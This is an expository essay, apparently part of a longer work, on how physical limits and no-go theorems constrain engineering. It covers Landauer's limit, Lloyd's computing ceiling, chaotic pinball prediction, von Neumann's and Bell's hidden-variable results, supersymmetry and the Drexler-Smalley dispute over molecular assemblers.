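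A designer who believed von Neumann's version would have ruled out computers that physics permits. There is no minimum amount of energy that a reversible step must dissipate, although in machines that work at the temperature of their surroundings, the dissipation falls to zero only as the speed does, much as with Carnot's engine. Bennett points to a natural process that comes close to reversible computing. When a cell copies DNA into RNA, some of the chemical reactions are reversible in practice as well as in principle.

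Bennett applied Landauer's principle to a puzzle posed by James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a being, now called Maxwell's demon, that moves heat from cold to hot without doing work by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. In a version that Leo Szilard published in 1929, the demon finds out which half of a box holds a single molecule, places a piston at the edge of the empty half and lets the molecule push it back. This yields *k*_B*T* ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings. Bennett's answer is that the demon's memory now contains a random bit, and clearing it for the next round takes at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of work, so the demon gains nothing.

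The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to describe a demon that can reset its memory without dissipating heat. It runs one routine if the molecule was on the left and another if it was on the right, and the second routine ends by changing the memory from its known state, "right", to "left". Each routine is reversible by itself. Bennett replies that both routines then return to the same first instruction, and nothing in the memory records which one the demon ran. Two logical states have merged into one, which requires the same heat dissipation as erasure.

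Bennett thinks more highly of another objection by Earman and Norton. If the demon obeys the second law, they argue, nobody needs Landauer's principle to show that it will fail, and if it does not, the principle cannot stop it. Bennett concedes that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he values it for showing which step must produce entropy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) disputes his choice of step and places the entropy production where the demon looks at the molecule. Both sides agree that the demon fails, but the disagreement matters to engineers. Copying a bit is a kind of measurement, and if every copy had to produce some minimum amount of entropy, reversible computers would too. Bennett replies that he and others have described explicit mechanisms that measure and copy without any such minimum.

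Experiments have come close to the limit for erasure. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites one by Antoine Bérut and colleagues (2012), who stored a bit in the position of a tiny bead that a laser held in one of two traps. They erased the bit by lowering the barrier between the traps and tilting them. The more slowly they erased it, the closer the average heat released came to the limit of *k*_B*T* ln 2.

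Whole circuits are still some way above Landauer's limit. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a small superconducting processor whose devices switch gradually and use about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. That is half of Landauer's limit at room temperature, but the processor runs at 4.2 kelvins, where the limit is 71 times lower. Cooling the processor does not get around the limit, because the heat has to be pumped out, and by Carnot's theorem moving a joule from 4.2 to 300 kelvins takes at least 70 joules of work. With an ideal refrigerator included, each operation takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The processor therefore uses about 35 times Landauer's limit, whether the comparison is made at 4.2 kelvins or at room temperature with refrigeration included. The company Vaire Computing designed its first test chip, in 2025, to recover some of the energy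 that an arithmetic circuit normally wastes.

Ordinary chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit. Nvidia rates its Rubin processor for AI at about 5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit arithmetic operations a second, and it draws roughly 2 kilowatts. If each arithmetic operation takes about 1,000 elementary logical operations, each logical operation uses 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 14,000 times the limit. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips that erase bits would reach the limit in less than 30 years, so designers have a reason to study reversible circuits now.

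### The fastest possible kilogram

A limit can be just as well proved and give engineers almost no guidance. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram could possibly be. He began with a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin about quantum systems. A system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs a time of at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

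2*E*/π*ħ*

operations per second. The most energy that a kilogram can supply is *mc*², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a ceiling of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The layout of the computer does not change the total number of operations it can perform per second. If a designer divides the energy among a thousand gates, each gate runs a thousand times more slowly, as Lloyd explains again in *Computational capacity of the universe*. Parallel computing can still suit some problems better.

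If the Rubin processor and its fittings weigh a kilogram, the same allowance of 1,000 logical operations gives a speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the ceiling is 10³¹ times higher. Doubling the speed every two years would take a little over 200 years to close that gap, so the ceiling doesn't help an engineer choose between two chip designs.

Most of the gap comes from the assumption that all the mass is available as energy for computing. Lloyd admits that the memory of such a machine would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at about 600 million kelvins. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require it to take in energy and shed heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He also works out a less extreme case, in which a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes with the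 electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. This gives about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which would still take some 130 years of doubling to reach.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* claims that gravity lowers the limit for Lloyd's laptop by three orders of magnitude if the machine works in parallel and by nine if it works serially. Even if this is right, lowering the limit by a factor of a billion does not change anyone's plans.

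Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the underlying theorem allows for the energy that acts on each bit. The energy in their mass contributes nothing to the computation. A ceiling based on the energy a designer can control would be much lower and far more useful, but it would depend on a claim about what engineers will never control, and there is no proof of that from physics.

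### Twelve bounces

A computer at Lloyd's limit could still fail to predict a bouncing ball. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a roughly constant factor at each step. Suppose they grow tenfold at every collision and a prediction is useless once the error reaches a centimetre. An observer who knows the starting position to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict four collisions. An instrument a thousand times better extends the forecast to seven. In general, if the error starts at *δ*, grows by a factor *g* each time and becomes too large at *Δ*, the forecast lasts for

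*N* = log(*Δ*/*δ*)/log *g*

steps. Better measurement improves *N* only through a logarithm, and a faster computer does not appear in the formula.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a series on such limits in 2023. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considered an idealised pinball table with three round disks of radius *R* = 2 centimetres, at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart. A ball moves between them without friction. If it strikes a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, the surface there faces a slightly different direction, and the reflection doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of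 a disk. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the game beyond 12 bounces, however intelligent they are or good their simulation is.

The figure of 12 depends on Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position to better than the width of an atom. That is not true for something as heavy as a pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits the precision of position and momentum together. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise leaves a position error of around 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces, though no launcher is anywhere near that precise. Heninger's starting error was too large by a factor of more than ten million, yet correcting it adds only ten bounces to the forecast, which shows how firm this kind of limit is.

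Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue more generally that a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, but still subject to physics, would do little better than people at some tasks. One of their examples is weather simulation, which after about ten days does worse than a guess from the historical averages for the place. The averages themselves remain predictable, as they often do in simple chaotic systems, although in some systems the statistics also change chaotically. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic errors.

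Heninger then claims that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calls the essay "a good example of the abuse of impossibility proofs". Good players score very well, and a reviewer there quotes a claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. Heninger had acknowledged their skill. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He treats this as support for his view, since the players have to avoid what they can't predict. The commenter replies that control usually consists of avoiding trouble.

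An agent can also control a chaotic system directly. Suppose a player could nudge the ball before each bounce and knew its path to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, where another measurement and nudge would remove it. The game could go on for a million bounces, though the player never predicts more than one or two ahead. The commenter's examples include fusion reactors, in which fast feedback holds a turbulent plasma in place, and the inverted pendulum, which stays upright without any prediction if a motor shakes its pivot quickly enough.

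Control theorists have proved that holding a system steady when its errors grow fivefold per step takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information at each step. A cheap camera supplies far more than that, so the limit on prediction hardly restricts control in pinball, as long as the player is allowed to touch the ball.

That condition does not always hold. Nobody can yet steer a hurricane, so the limit on forecasts does restrict what a government can do about one. The commenter points out that a government can still discourage people from building houses on the coast, decades ahead and without knowing any storm's path. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the same point about AI systems, which could look for plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos ruled out effective planning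 by machines, it would also have ruled it out for humans. The critics are right about skill, but they have not refuted the calculation. Anyone betting on the path of an untouched ball will still do no better than chance after a couple of dozen bounces.

### What makes a physical limit strong

A limit can be no more certain than the law behind it. The second law of thermodynamics has survived two centuries of attempts to break it, and physicists also know why it holds. It is a statistical law, so exceptions are possible in principle. Moving 100 joules of heat from a body at 300 kelvins to one at 800 kelvins without doing work would reduce entropy by 0.21 joules per kelvin, and the probability of that happening by chance is about e raised to the power of −1.5 × 10²². Drexler accepted a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ for an error in his machines. At the scale of a single bit, exceptions are common. One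 erasure in Bérut's apparatus could release less heat than *k*_B*T* ln 2, because the limit applies to the average over many erasures.

An argument from a physical law to a limit should add few assumptions, and whether they overestimate or underestimate what is possible matters as much as how many there are. A physicist setting a safe ceiling has to overestimate, whereas Drexler underestimates performance to keep his claims about capability safe. Lloyd allows a kilogram of matter to become pure energy under perfect control, so his ceiling holds however clever engineers turn out to be, but it is too high to be useful. Heninger's figure of 12 bounces instead depends on two restrictions, that nobody can measure more finely than an atom and that nobody touches the ball, so it fails for any player who can make finer measurements or touch the ball.

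A strong limit also applies to a precisely defined quantity that people care about. Carnot's theorem bounds the work an engine gets from each joule of heat, which is very nearly what the owner of a steam engine pays for. Von Neumann had the right minimum energy but applied it to each logical operation instead of each erased bit. Heninger bounds the number of pinball bounces that a player can predict, but players compete for points, and he doesn't calculate how the limit on predicting bounces affects scores.

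## The case for treating no-go theorems as guides

Carnot's limit rests on a well-tested law, but physicists sometimes base impossibility proofs on assumptions that nobody has examined. In *No-Go Theorems*, the philosopher of science Dardashti (2021) describes several such proofs that physicists thought had closed a line of research until someone found a way around them. He concludes that a no-go theorem, at least when it is new, is mainly a guide to what to try next. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online physics reference, similarly says that such theorems often bring out loopholes in common arguments.

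### What has to give

Dardashti describes a no-go result as a contradiction with five elements. The derivation starts from physical assumptions P and the mathematical structures M that represent them, within a framework F, which can be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a simplified model. Its conclusion is compared with a goal G and sometimes with background assumptions B, which are well-supported beliefs that the derivation did not use. If the conclusion conflicts with G or B, at least one of the five elements must be given up.

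The single-stage rocket that could not reach orbit is a small example. G is reaching orbit, P is the assumed exhaust speed and the fraction of the rocket's mass that is structure, M is the calculus behind the rocket equation, and F is a model of a vehicle that stays in one piece. B could include the acceleration that a crew can survive, which rules out launching the crew from a gun. An engineer can change any of these except M, for example by giving up on orbit (G), using a better fuel (P), or adding a second stage (F).

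Physicists most often give up the goal, because the other elements look like established science. How much they lose by doing so depends on why they wanted the goal. In 1981 Holger Bech Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that a computer cannot simulate particles like neutrinos on a grid of points in space and time. The goal was practical: physicists only wanted to do certain calculations, so any other method would serve. In 1992 David Kaplan found another method by giving the grid an extra dimension, which is a change to M.

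Dardashti draws five lessons. First, no-go theorems have more parts than physicists usually state. Second, logic alone does not settle which part to give up. Third, a theorem therefore has no unique implication, and physicists who trust its assumptions to different degrees can reasonably draw different conclusions. Fourth, the mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets, because an experiment can show that one structure is inadequate but cannot rule out all the broader ones. Nobody can list them all. Fifth, no-go theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems".

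### Von Neumann's proof of 1932

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how probable each result of a measurement is. Some physicists hoped that the theory was incomplete and that further facts about each particle, called hidden variables, fixed the result in advance. Von Neumann seemed to rule out hidden variables in his 1932 book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics.

The spin of an electron shows how. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let *X* and *Y* be the spins along two perpendicular directions, which no apparatus can measure at the same time. Quantum mechanics still defines *X* + *Y*, by adding the mathematical operators that represent the two spins. This sum equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal between the two directions, so an experimenter measures it by turning the apparatus to 45 degrees and multiplying the result by √2. The answer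 is always about +1.41 or −1.41.

Von Neumann assumed that averages add:

Exp(*aR* + *bS*) = *a* Exp(*R*) + *b* Exp(*S*).

Here Exp is the average over many measurements, *R* and *S* are any two quantities, and *a* and *b* are numbers. He required this even when nobody can measure *R* and *S* together, and ordinary quantum states obey it. But he also applied it to groups of particles with identical hidden variables. Within such a group, every measurement of a quantity gives the same result, so the average is that result. The value of *X* + *Y* would then have to equal the value of *X* plus the value of *Y*. Those two values add up to 2, 0 or −2, never to 1.41 or −1.41, so if the rule holds, no such groups exist.

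Von Neumann's general proof covers every quantum system. He showed that, under his assumptions, the average of a quantity *R* over any group of systems must equal Tr(*UR*), written Exp(*R*) = Tr(*UR*), where *U* is an operator describing the group and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a spin, the average along any direction is then the component, in that direction, of a fixed arrow no longer than 1. Hidden variables would require this average to be exactly +1 or −1 in every direction, but it is 0 at right angles to the arrow.

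Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, found the gap in 1935. Mermin and Schack (2018) give her argument in translation in *Homer nodded*. She agreed that averages add in ordinary quantum states, because this follows from the way the theory calculates them. But if physicists discovered a new feature and used it to select some of the particles, averages need not add within that selection. By assuming that they would, von Neumann had assumed that no such feature exists, which was what he had to prove.

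John Bell, a physicist at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, published a toy model in 1966 that confirms her point. In a simplified version, electrons for which *X* is certain to be +1 each have a hidden number *λ*, drawn at random between −1 and 1. A measurement at an angle *θ* to the first direction gives +1 if *λ* is less than cos *θ*, and −1 otherwise. The probability of +1 is then (1 + cos *θ*)/2, exactly as in quantum mechanics.

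| Hidden number *λ* | Share of electrons | *X* | *Y* | Value of *X* plus value of *Y* | Result of measuring *X* + *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 0 to 0.71 | 35% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| 0.71 to 1 | 15% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ for every electron, but their averages are equal. Von Neumann's rule therefore holds for averages over the whole group, where experiments can check it, but fails for every value of the hidden number.

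The physicist David Bohm had already published a hidden-variable theory in 1952 that covers much more than a single spin. Each particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. If the starting positions have the right statistical distribution, the predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, describes Bohm's example of a particle with high energy in an empty box. In Bohm's theory the particle is at rest. Measuring its momentum changes the guiding wave, which sends the particle left or right with equal probability. The experimenter gets the usual quantum result, but that result is not the momentum the particle had before the measurement.

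Bell later wrote that in Bohm's papers he had seen the impossible done. In 1966 he made the same criticism of von Neumann's proof that Hermann had made, without knowing her work. He argued that hidden states have to reproduce the quantum results only when averaged over, so there is no reason to require each one to obey the addition rule individually. In a 1988 interview he called the proof "not merely false but *foolish*".

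### Two readings of the same proof

Bub thinks that Bell misread von Neumann. If nobody can measure *X* and *Y* together, the meaning of their sum is unclear, and on Bub's reading von Neumann used the addition rule to define it. Since a definition cannot be false, a hidden-variable theory must instead violate the assumption that adding the operators for *X* and *Y* gives the operator for their sum. On this view von Neumann proved something true and useful, namely that the probabilities of quantum mechanics cannot simply reflect the values that particles had, before measurement, for the quantities that the operators represent. Bohm's theory is consistent with this, since a momentum measurement in that theory does not reveal the particle's earlier momentum.

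Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann had another way to define the sum, as whatever quantity corresponds to the sum of the operators. The addition rule is then a substantive claim, and it is false for hidden states. Of the last two columns in the table, Bub uses the name *X* + *Y* for the sum of the two values, while Mermin and Schack use it for the measured result. The toy model and Bohm's theory work under either definition. Both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about which assumption fails, as Dardashti would expect.

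They also disagree about what von Neumann claimed. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, points out that von Neumann wrote only, in the introduction to his book, that hidden variables would hardly be possible in a satisfactory way. But later in the book von Neumann wrote that if they existed, quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false". That claim is too strong for a theory like Bohm's, which makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

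Dardashti says physicists took von Neumann's proof to rule out hidden variables for thirty years, and that it stopped a research programme. As late as 1963 Josef Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron called it an "early and rather decisive answer". But Dieks finds that leading physicists of the 1950s understood what von Neumann had shown. They objected to Bohm's theory because in it measurements generally fail to reveal the properties particles already have, not because they thought the theory impossible. The proof may therefore have discouraged less work than the usual story suggests.

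### Coleman, Mandula and supersymmetry

The theorem Dardashti studies most closely is about symmetries. External symmetries act on space and time. Moving an experiment, turning it or setting it in steady motion leaves the laws of physics unchanged, and these operations together form the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries act on other properties, such as whether a particle is a proton or a neutron. The strong nuclear force acts almost equally on both, so exchanging them makes little difference to it.

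It is easy to put the two kinds side by side, in a combination where the order of an internal and an external operation never matters. Mathematicians call this a direct product. It explains nothing new, as the neutron and proton show. Let *I* be an operation that turns a neutron |n⟩ into a proton, and let *P* stand for energy and momentum, so that *P*² gives the square of the mass *m* in suitable units. If the order of *P* and *I* does not matter, then

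*P*²*I*|n⟩ = *IP*²|n⟩ = *m*²*I*|n⟩,

and the proton has exactly the neutron's mass. The real masses differ by 0.14 percent. In the 1960s physicists hoped to explain the difference with a closer combination, in which the order did matter. They also hoped to put particles with different charges and spins into one family. A symmetry called SU(6) did this for slow particles. It united eight particles of spin ½, which have two spin states each, with ten of spin 3/2, which have four, in a family of 16 + 40 = 56 states. But nobody managed to extend it to fit relativity.

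From 1964 a series of theorems explained why. W. D. McGlinn's first one was pure group theory and assumed that the larger symmetry contained nothing beyond the two original ones. Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh dropped that restriction in 1965. He found that closer combinations were mathematically possible but physically unreasonable, and one type needed translations in more than four dimensions. His proof covered only symmetries built from a finite number of generators, the small operations that produce all the rest. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula removed this limitation by changing the framework. They considered symmetries of the S-matrix, which gives the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide, and they stated five conditions:

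- The full symmetry contains the Poincaré group.
- All particles have positive energy, and only a finite number of types lie below any given mass.
- The numbers that describe how particles bounce off each other vary smoothly (technically, they are analytic) with the energy and the momentum exchanged.
- At almost every energy, any two particles scatter off each other.
- The generators act on momenta in a certain mathematical form, a condition that Coleman and Mandula admitted was "both technical and ugly".

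Under these conditions, the only possible combination is the direct product. When two particles bounce off each other, conservation of energy and momentum leaves the scattering angle free. A symmetry that mixed with space and time would add another conserved quantity tied to the direction of motion, which would allow scattering at only a few angles. But because the scattering amplitude varies smoothly with angle, it would then have to be zero at every angle, and the particles would not scatter at all.

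The theorem ended most work on the problem, but within seven years three groups had found a combination that it seemed to rule out. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman published theirs in Moscow in 1971, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov in 1972, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino in 1974. Coleman and Mandula had described symmetries with a Lie algebra, in which two generators *A* and *B* combine as *AB* − *BA*. The three groups used a graded Lie algebra, in which some pairs combine as *AB* + *BA* instead. Each of the new generators *Q* changes a particle's spin by ½, and *QQ*† + *Q*†*Q*, where *Q*† is the adjoint of *Q*, gives a combination of energy and momentum. This symmetry, called supersymmetry, therefore links an operation that changes one type of particle into another to movement in space and time.

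None of the first papers on supersymmetry cited Coleman and Mandula. Volkov and Akulov wanted to describe the neutrino. Wess and Zumino were extending a two-dimensional theory from string theory, and mentioned the theorem only in a footnote to their second paper. This is awkward for Dardashti, because it shows that the theorem had not stopped research on the subject, but doesn't show that it guided anyone to a way around it. The list of conditions would not have helped much either, since it omitted the use of Lie algebras. Mathematicians had described graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, so a physicist in 1967 could have found the way around the theorem by asking what Coleman and Mandula had left unstated, but the published papers give no evidence that anyone did.

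Supersymmetry also achieves less than physicists hoped for in the 1960s. In its simplest form, the members of a family differ in spin but have the same charge, so it does not unite particles of different charge as SU(6) did. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius extended the analysis to graded Lie algebras and showed that supersymmetry is essentially the only additional symmetry these allow. It is a mathematically sound way around the theorem, but experiments have found none of the partner particles it predicts, and nobody knows whether it describes nature.

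### What a theorem leaves open to an engineer

A theorem can rule out one goal without ruling out a very similar one. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, shows this with a result that Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger published in 1989. A source prepares three particles together and sends them far apart to three experimenters, who each measure the spin of one particle along *x* or *y*. Quantum mechanics predicts that the three results always multiply to +1 if one experimenter measures along *x* and the other two along *y*, and to −1 if all three measure along *x*.

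Suppose each particle's measurement results are fixed before the particles separate, and nothing passes between them afterwards. To match the predictions of quantum mechanics, *x*₁*y*₂*y*₃, *y*₁*x*₂*y*₃ and *y*₁*y*₂*x*₃ must all equal 1. Their product is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, because each *y* appears twice and its square is 1, so *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ must also equal 1. Quantum mechanics predicts −1, so no set of predetermined results can match all four predictions. Many physicists consider this a stronger result than Bell's theorem, because a single run could in principle reveal the conflict, while Bell's theorem needs statistics from many runs.

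Cuffaro asks instead whether an engineer could build an ordinary machine that imitates the results. The experimenters have to bring their results together to compare them, which gives the parts of the machine time to exchange signals slower than light. They need to send only one bit. The three parts start with answers that multiply to −1. The second part tells the first whether it measured along *y*, and the first reverses its answer if either of them did. When all three measure along *x*, the product stays at −1. In the other three cases, at least one of the first two parts measured along *y*, so the product becomes +1.

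As an account of nature, this would be a conspiracy, and Cuffaro would not spend research money on testing it. But someone may well build a machine to deceive people. Cuffaro imagines a man called Ray who claims that a sealed box is a quantum computer, and offers as evidence a calculation that depends on these three-particle states. A sceptic can answer with a blueprint for an ordinary machine that needs one extra bit. Ray can dismiss the blueprint only if the machine would need enormous resources. It probably would if his calculation uses measurements in arbitrary directions on three or more particles, because the number of bits then seems to have no upper limit. The statistical results of such measurements are therefore better evidence for Ray than the more striking all-or-nothing results.

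Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, objects to the whole search for negative results, which he says has become an industry. He finds the main conditions of several recent theorems controversial. He also thinks that physicists prove what cannot exist before doing "the really hard job" (quoted in Dardashti) of working out what quantum theory says does exist. The history of hidden variables partly supports him, since Hermann's criticism attracted little notice while Bohm's fully worked-out theory impressed Bell. But in Bohm's theory a measurement on one particle can instantly affect another far away, and Bell wanted to know whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature. Answering that took a negative theorem, because studying Bohm's theory alone could not show what all such theories must share.

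### Theorems that grew stronger

In all of Dardashti's main examples, someone found a way round the theorem. He adds that Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten's 1980 proof that the graviton cannot be made of smaller particles now has many counterexamples too. But he chose these cases, and nobody has counted the theorems that held. *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) takes the opposite view, that an experiment contradicting the assumptions of a no-go theorem rules out a philosophical prejudice for every future theory worth considering. The second law of thermodynamics has survived every attempt to break it, which is good evidence that some prohibitions last. Bell's theorem of 1964 is a harder test for Dardashti, because it deals with the same subject as von Neumann's proof.

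In the version that experimenters usually test, Alice measures *A* or *A*′ on one particle and Bob measures *B* or *B*′ on another, and every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry all four answers with them, then

*AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′).

*B* and *B*′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, and its average cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts 2√2, or about 2.83, for spins measured in directions 45 degrees apart.

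Early experiments gave values above 2 but left loopholes. The detectors missed many particles, and the ones they caught might not have been typical. In some experiments, a signal could also have passed from one side to the other in time to affect the result. In 2015 a group at Delft, in the Netherlands, closed both loopholes at once. They used electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, finished each measurement before light could cross that distance, and got 2.42 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The theorem had not changed, but in Dardashti's terms the experiments strengthened B, because any theory now has to match the measured correlations.

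Theorists have also tried to change P. Some suggested that a measurement might influence the past or a distant place, which could preserve an ordinary picture of reality, but these attempts to get round the prohibition led to broader ones. *Causation does not explain contextuality* (2017) allowed every possible causal arrangement and still found that hidden-variable models must be contextual, which roughly means that details that make no difference to the observed probabilities must make a difference inside the model. *Classical causal models cannot faithfully explain Bell nonlocality or Kochen-Specker contextuality* (2019) extends the same kind of result. An explanation is faithful if it has no influences whose effects happen to cancel exactly in the data.

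In *Bell's go theorem*, Catani, van der Schaaf and Soares Barbosa (2026) try changing M instead. They reject the list of four answers because no experiment can make all four measurements on one pair of particles. They replace it with "records", each of which links only two of the possible experiments. One record might link the experiment that measures *A* and *B* to the one that measures *A* and *B*′. It gives the same answer for *A* in both, but no answer for *A*′. Probabilities add up as usual within each experiment but not across experiments that exclude each other. The average can then reach any value up to 4, the arithmetic maximum. Catani and colleagues count this as local because Alice's answer does not depend on what Bob measures.

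This is the kind of work that Dardashti recommends, but it is far from complete. If local causality permits every value up to 4, something else has to explain why quantum mechanics stops at 2.83, and Catani and colleagues can only speculate about what that is. They also assume that nobody can use these correlations to send a signal faster than light, although they hope to derive this later. A sceptic could add that they have kept the word "local" by changing its meaning.

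None of this would help anyone build two boxes that average more than 2 without exchanging signals. If the boxes look up their answers in ordinary memories, all four answers exist and the average cannot exceed 2. The designer built the boxes to satisfy the assumptions, so knows they hold. But physicists explaining nature can still choose which assumption to give up. Bohm's followers give up locality, and Catani and colleagues give up the list of answers.

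Dardashti can accept all this, because he claims only that no-go theorems are go theorems "at first". When people try to replace an assumption and fail, he says, the case for impossibility gets stronger. That answers the objection, but he doesn't explain how to tell when "at first" is over. Without a test, any outcome would fit his view, because he could call the theorem a guide if someone found a way round it and call the exploration finished if nobody did. Counting years is not a good test, since Hermann found von Neumann's gap in three years and Jauch and Piron still relied on the proof after thirty-one.

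A better test is how much support each assumption already has. The bound on sorting was certain once it was proved, because "a method that compares pairs" is a mathematical definition that no discovery about nature can upset. Carnot's limit had good support from the start, since inventors had been failing to build perpetual-motion machines for centuries. Von Neumann's addition rule had no support for hidden states, where he needed it, because nobody had ever examined one. Coleman and Mandula's theorem combined well-supported and weakly supported assumptions. Relativity had passed many tests by 1967, but physicists used Lie algebras mainly because these had always worked before, and they got around the theorem by replacing them.

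## Does a sound design on paper show that a machine can be built?

A design on paper, like a no-go theorem, depends on its assumptions, and some of the assumptions in Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing had never been tested experimentally. The proposal is a good test case because a Nobel laureate in chemistry declared it impossible, Drexler answered him in print, and experimenters have since carried out some of the steps the two men disputed.

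### What Drexler claimed

Molecules in a flask collide at random, so a chemist gets the right product by choosing molecules that tend to react at one spot. Drexler proposes a method he calls mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the chosen spot on a workpiece, so that the molecule's position determines where the bond forms.

Some of this needs no new evidence. Enzymes already hold molecules in position while they react, and chemists already grow diamond from gas. But nobody had built the devices, so Drexler's figure of a million operations a second came from calculation, and so did his claim that they would be as reliable as the switches in a computer. He based both on transition-state theory, which gives the rate of a reaction as roughly

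(*k*_B*T*/*h*) e^(−*B*/*k*_B*T*),

where *h* is Planck's constant and *B* is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. At room temperature the first factor is about 6 × 10¹² per second. If *B* is 10 *k*_B*T*, the reaction takes on average a 280th of a microsecond, so molecules that stay together for a whole microsecond practically never fail to react. If *B* is 20 *k*_B*T*, they react only about once in 80 attempts. The difference between the two barriers is about 0.26 electronvolts, and the usual methods of quantum chemistry can be wrong by a good part of that. Drexler can leave a margin by using only reactions with very low barriers, but he then needs enough of them to build something useful.

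### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that we would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots.

Finney (2001) posted the core of Smalley's argument to a mailing list. The bond between two atoms depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so a robot that adds one atom must also control its neighbours, with a separate arm for each. But the reaction happens in a region about a nanometre wide, and the arms, which are also made of atoms, are too fat to fit in it. They are also too sticky, so an atom may not come off the arm in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental. If he was right, the machine is physically impossible, however much time or money is spent on it.

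Drexler replied with an open letter, and in December 2003 Chemical & Engineering News printed it with three more letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange. Drexler wrote that his machines have no such fingers. As a reactive molecule approaches the workpiece, its atoms stay bonded to one another, so they don't need separate arms.

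An illustration of Drexler's beside the letters shows how a tool could release a reactive carbon group. The tool presses the group onto the workpiece, where it bonds without crossing an energy barrier. The tool then turns 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond between it and the carbon, and pulls away to break the other half. Whether a tool is too sticky therefore depends on which bond is weaker when the tool pulls away, and a designer can choose that.

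Smalley had refuted a machine that Drexler did not propose, and he then turned to enzymes. He agreed that a tool like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that it would work only in water and so could never make silicon or steel. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reported this as a concession and played down the condition about water. That condition was too strong, since Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that an enzyme could work at 100 °C in an organic solvent containing almost no water. But their result does little to show that an enzyme-like tool could make silicon.

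Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. He argued that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site would do what water does for an enzyme. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most side reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the conditions or make something else.

Smalley's last letter contains his best objection. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires many atoms to move in the right way at once. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions and products would work reliably. A short list would not rule out mechanosynthesis, but it could make it nearly useless. In 2003 neither he nor Drexler had the evidence to settle the question.

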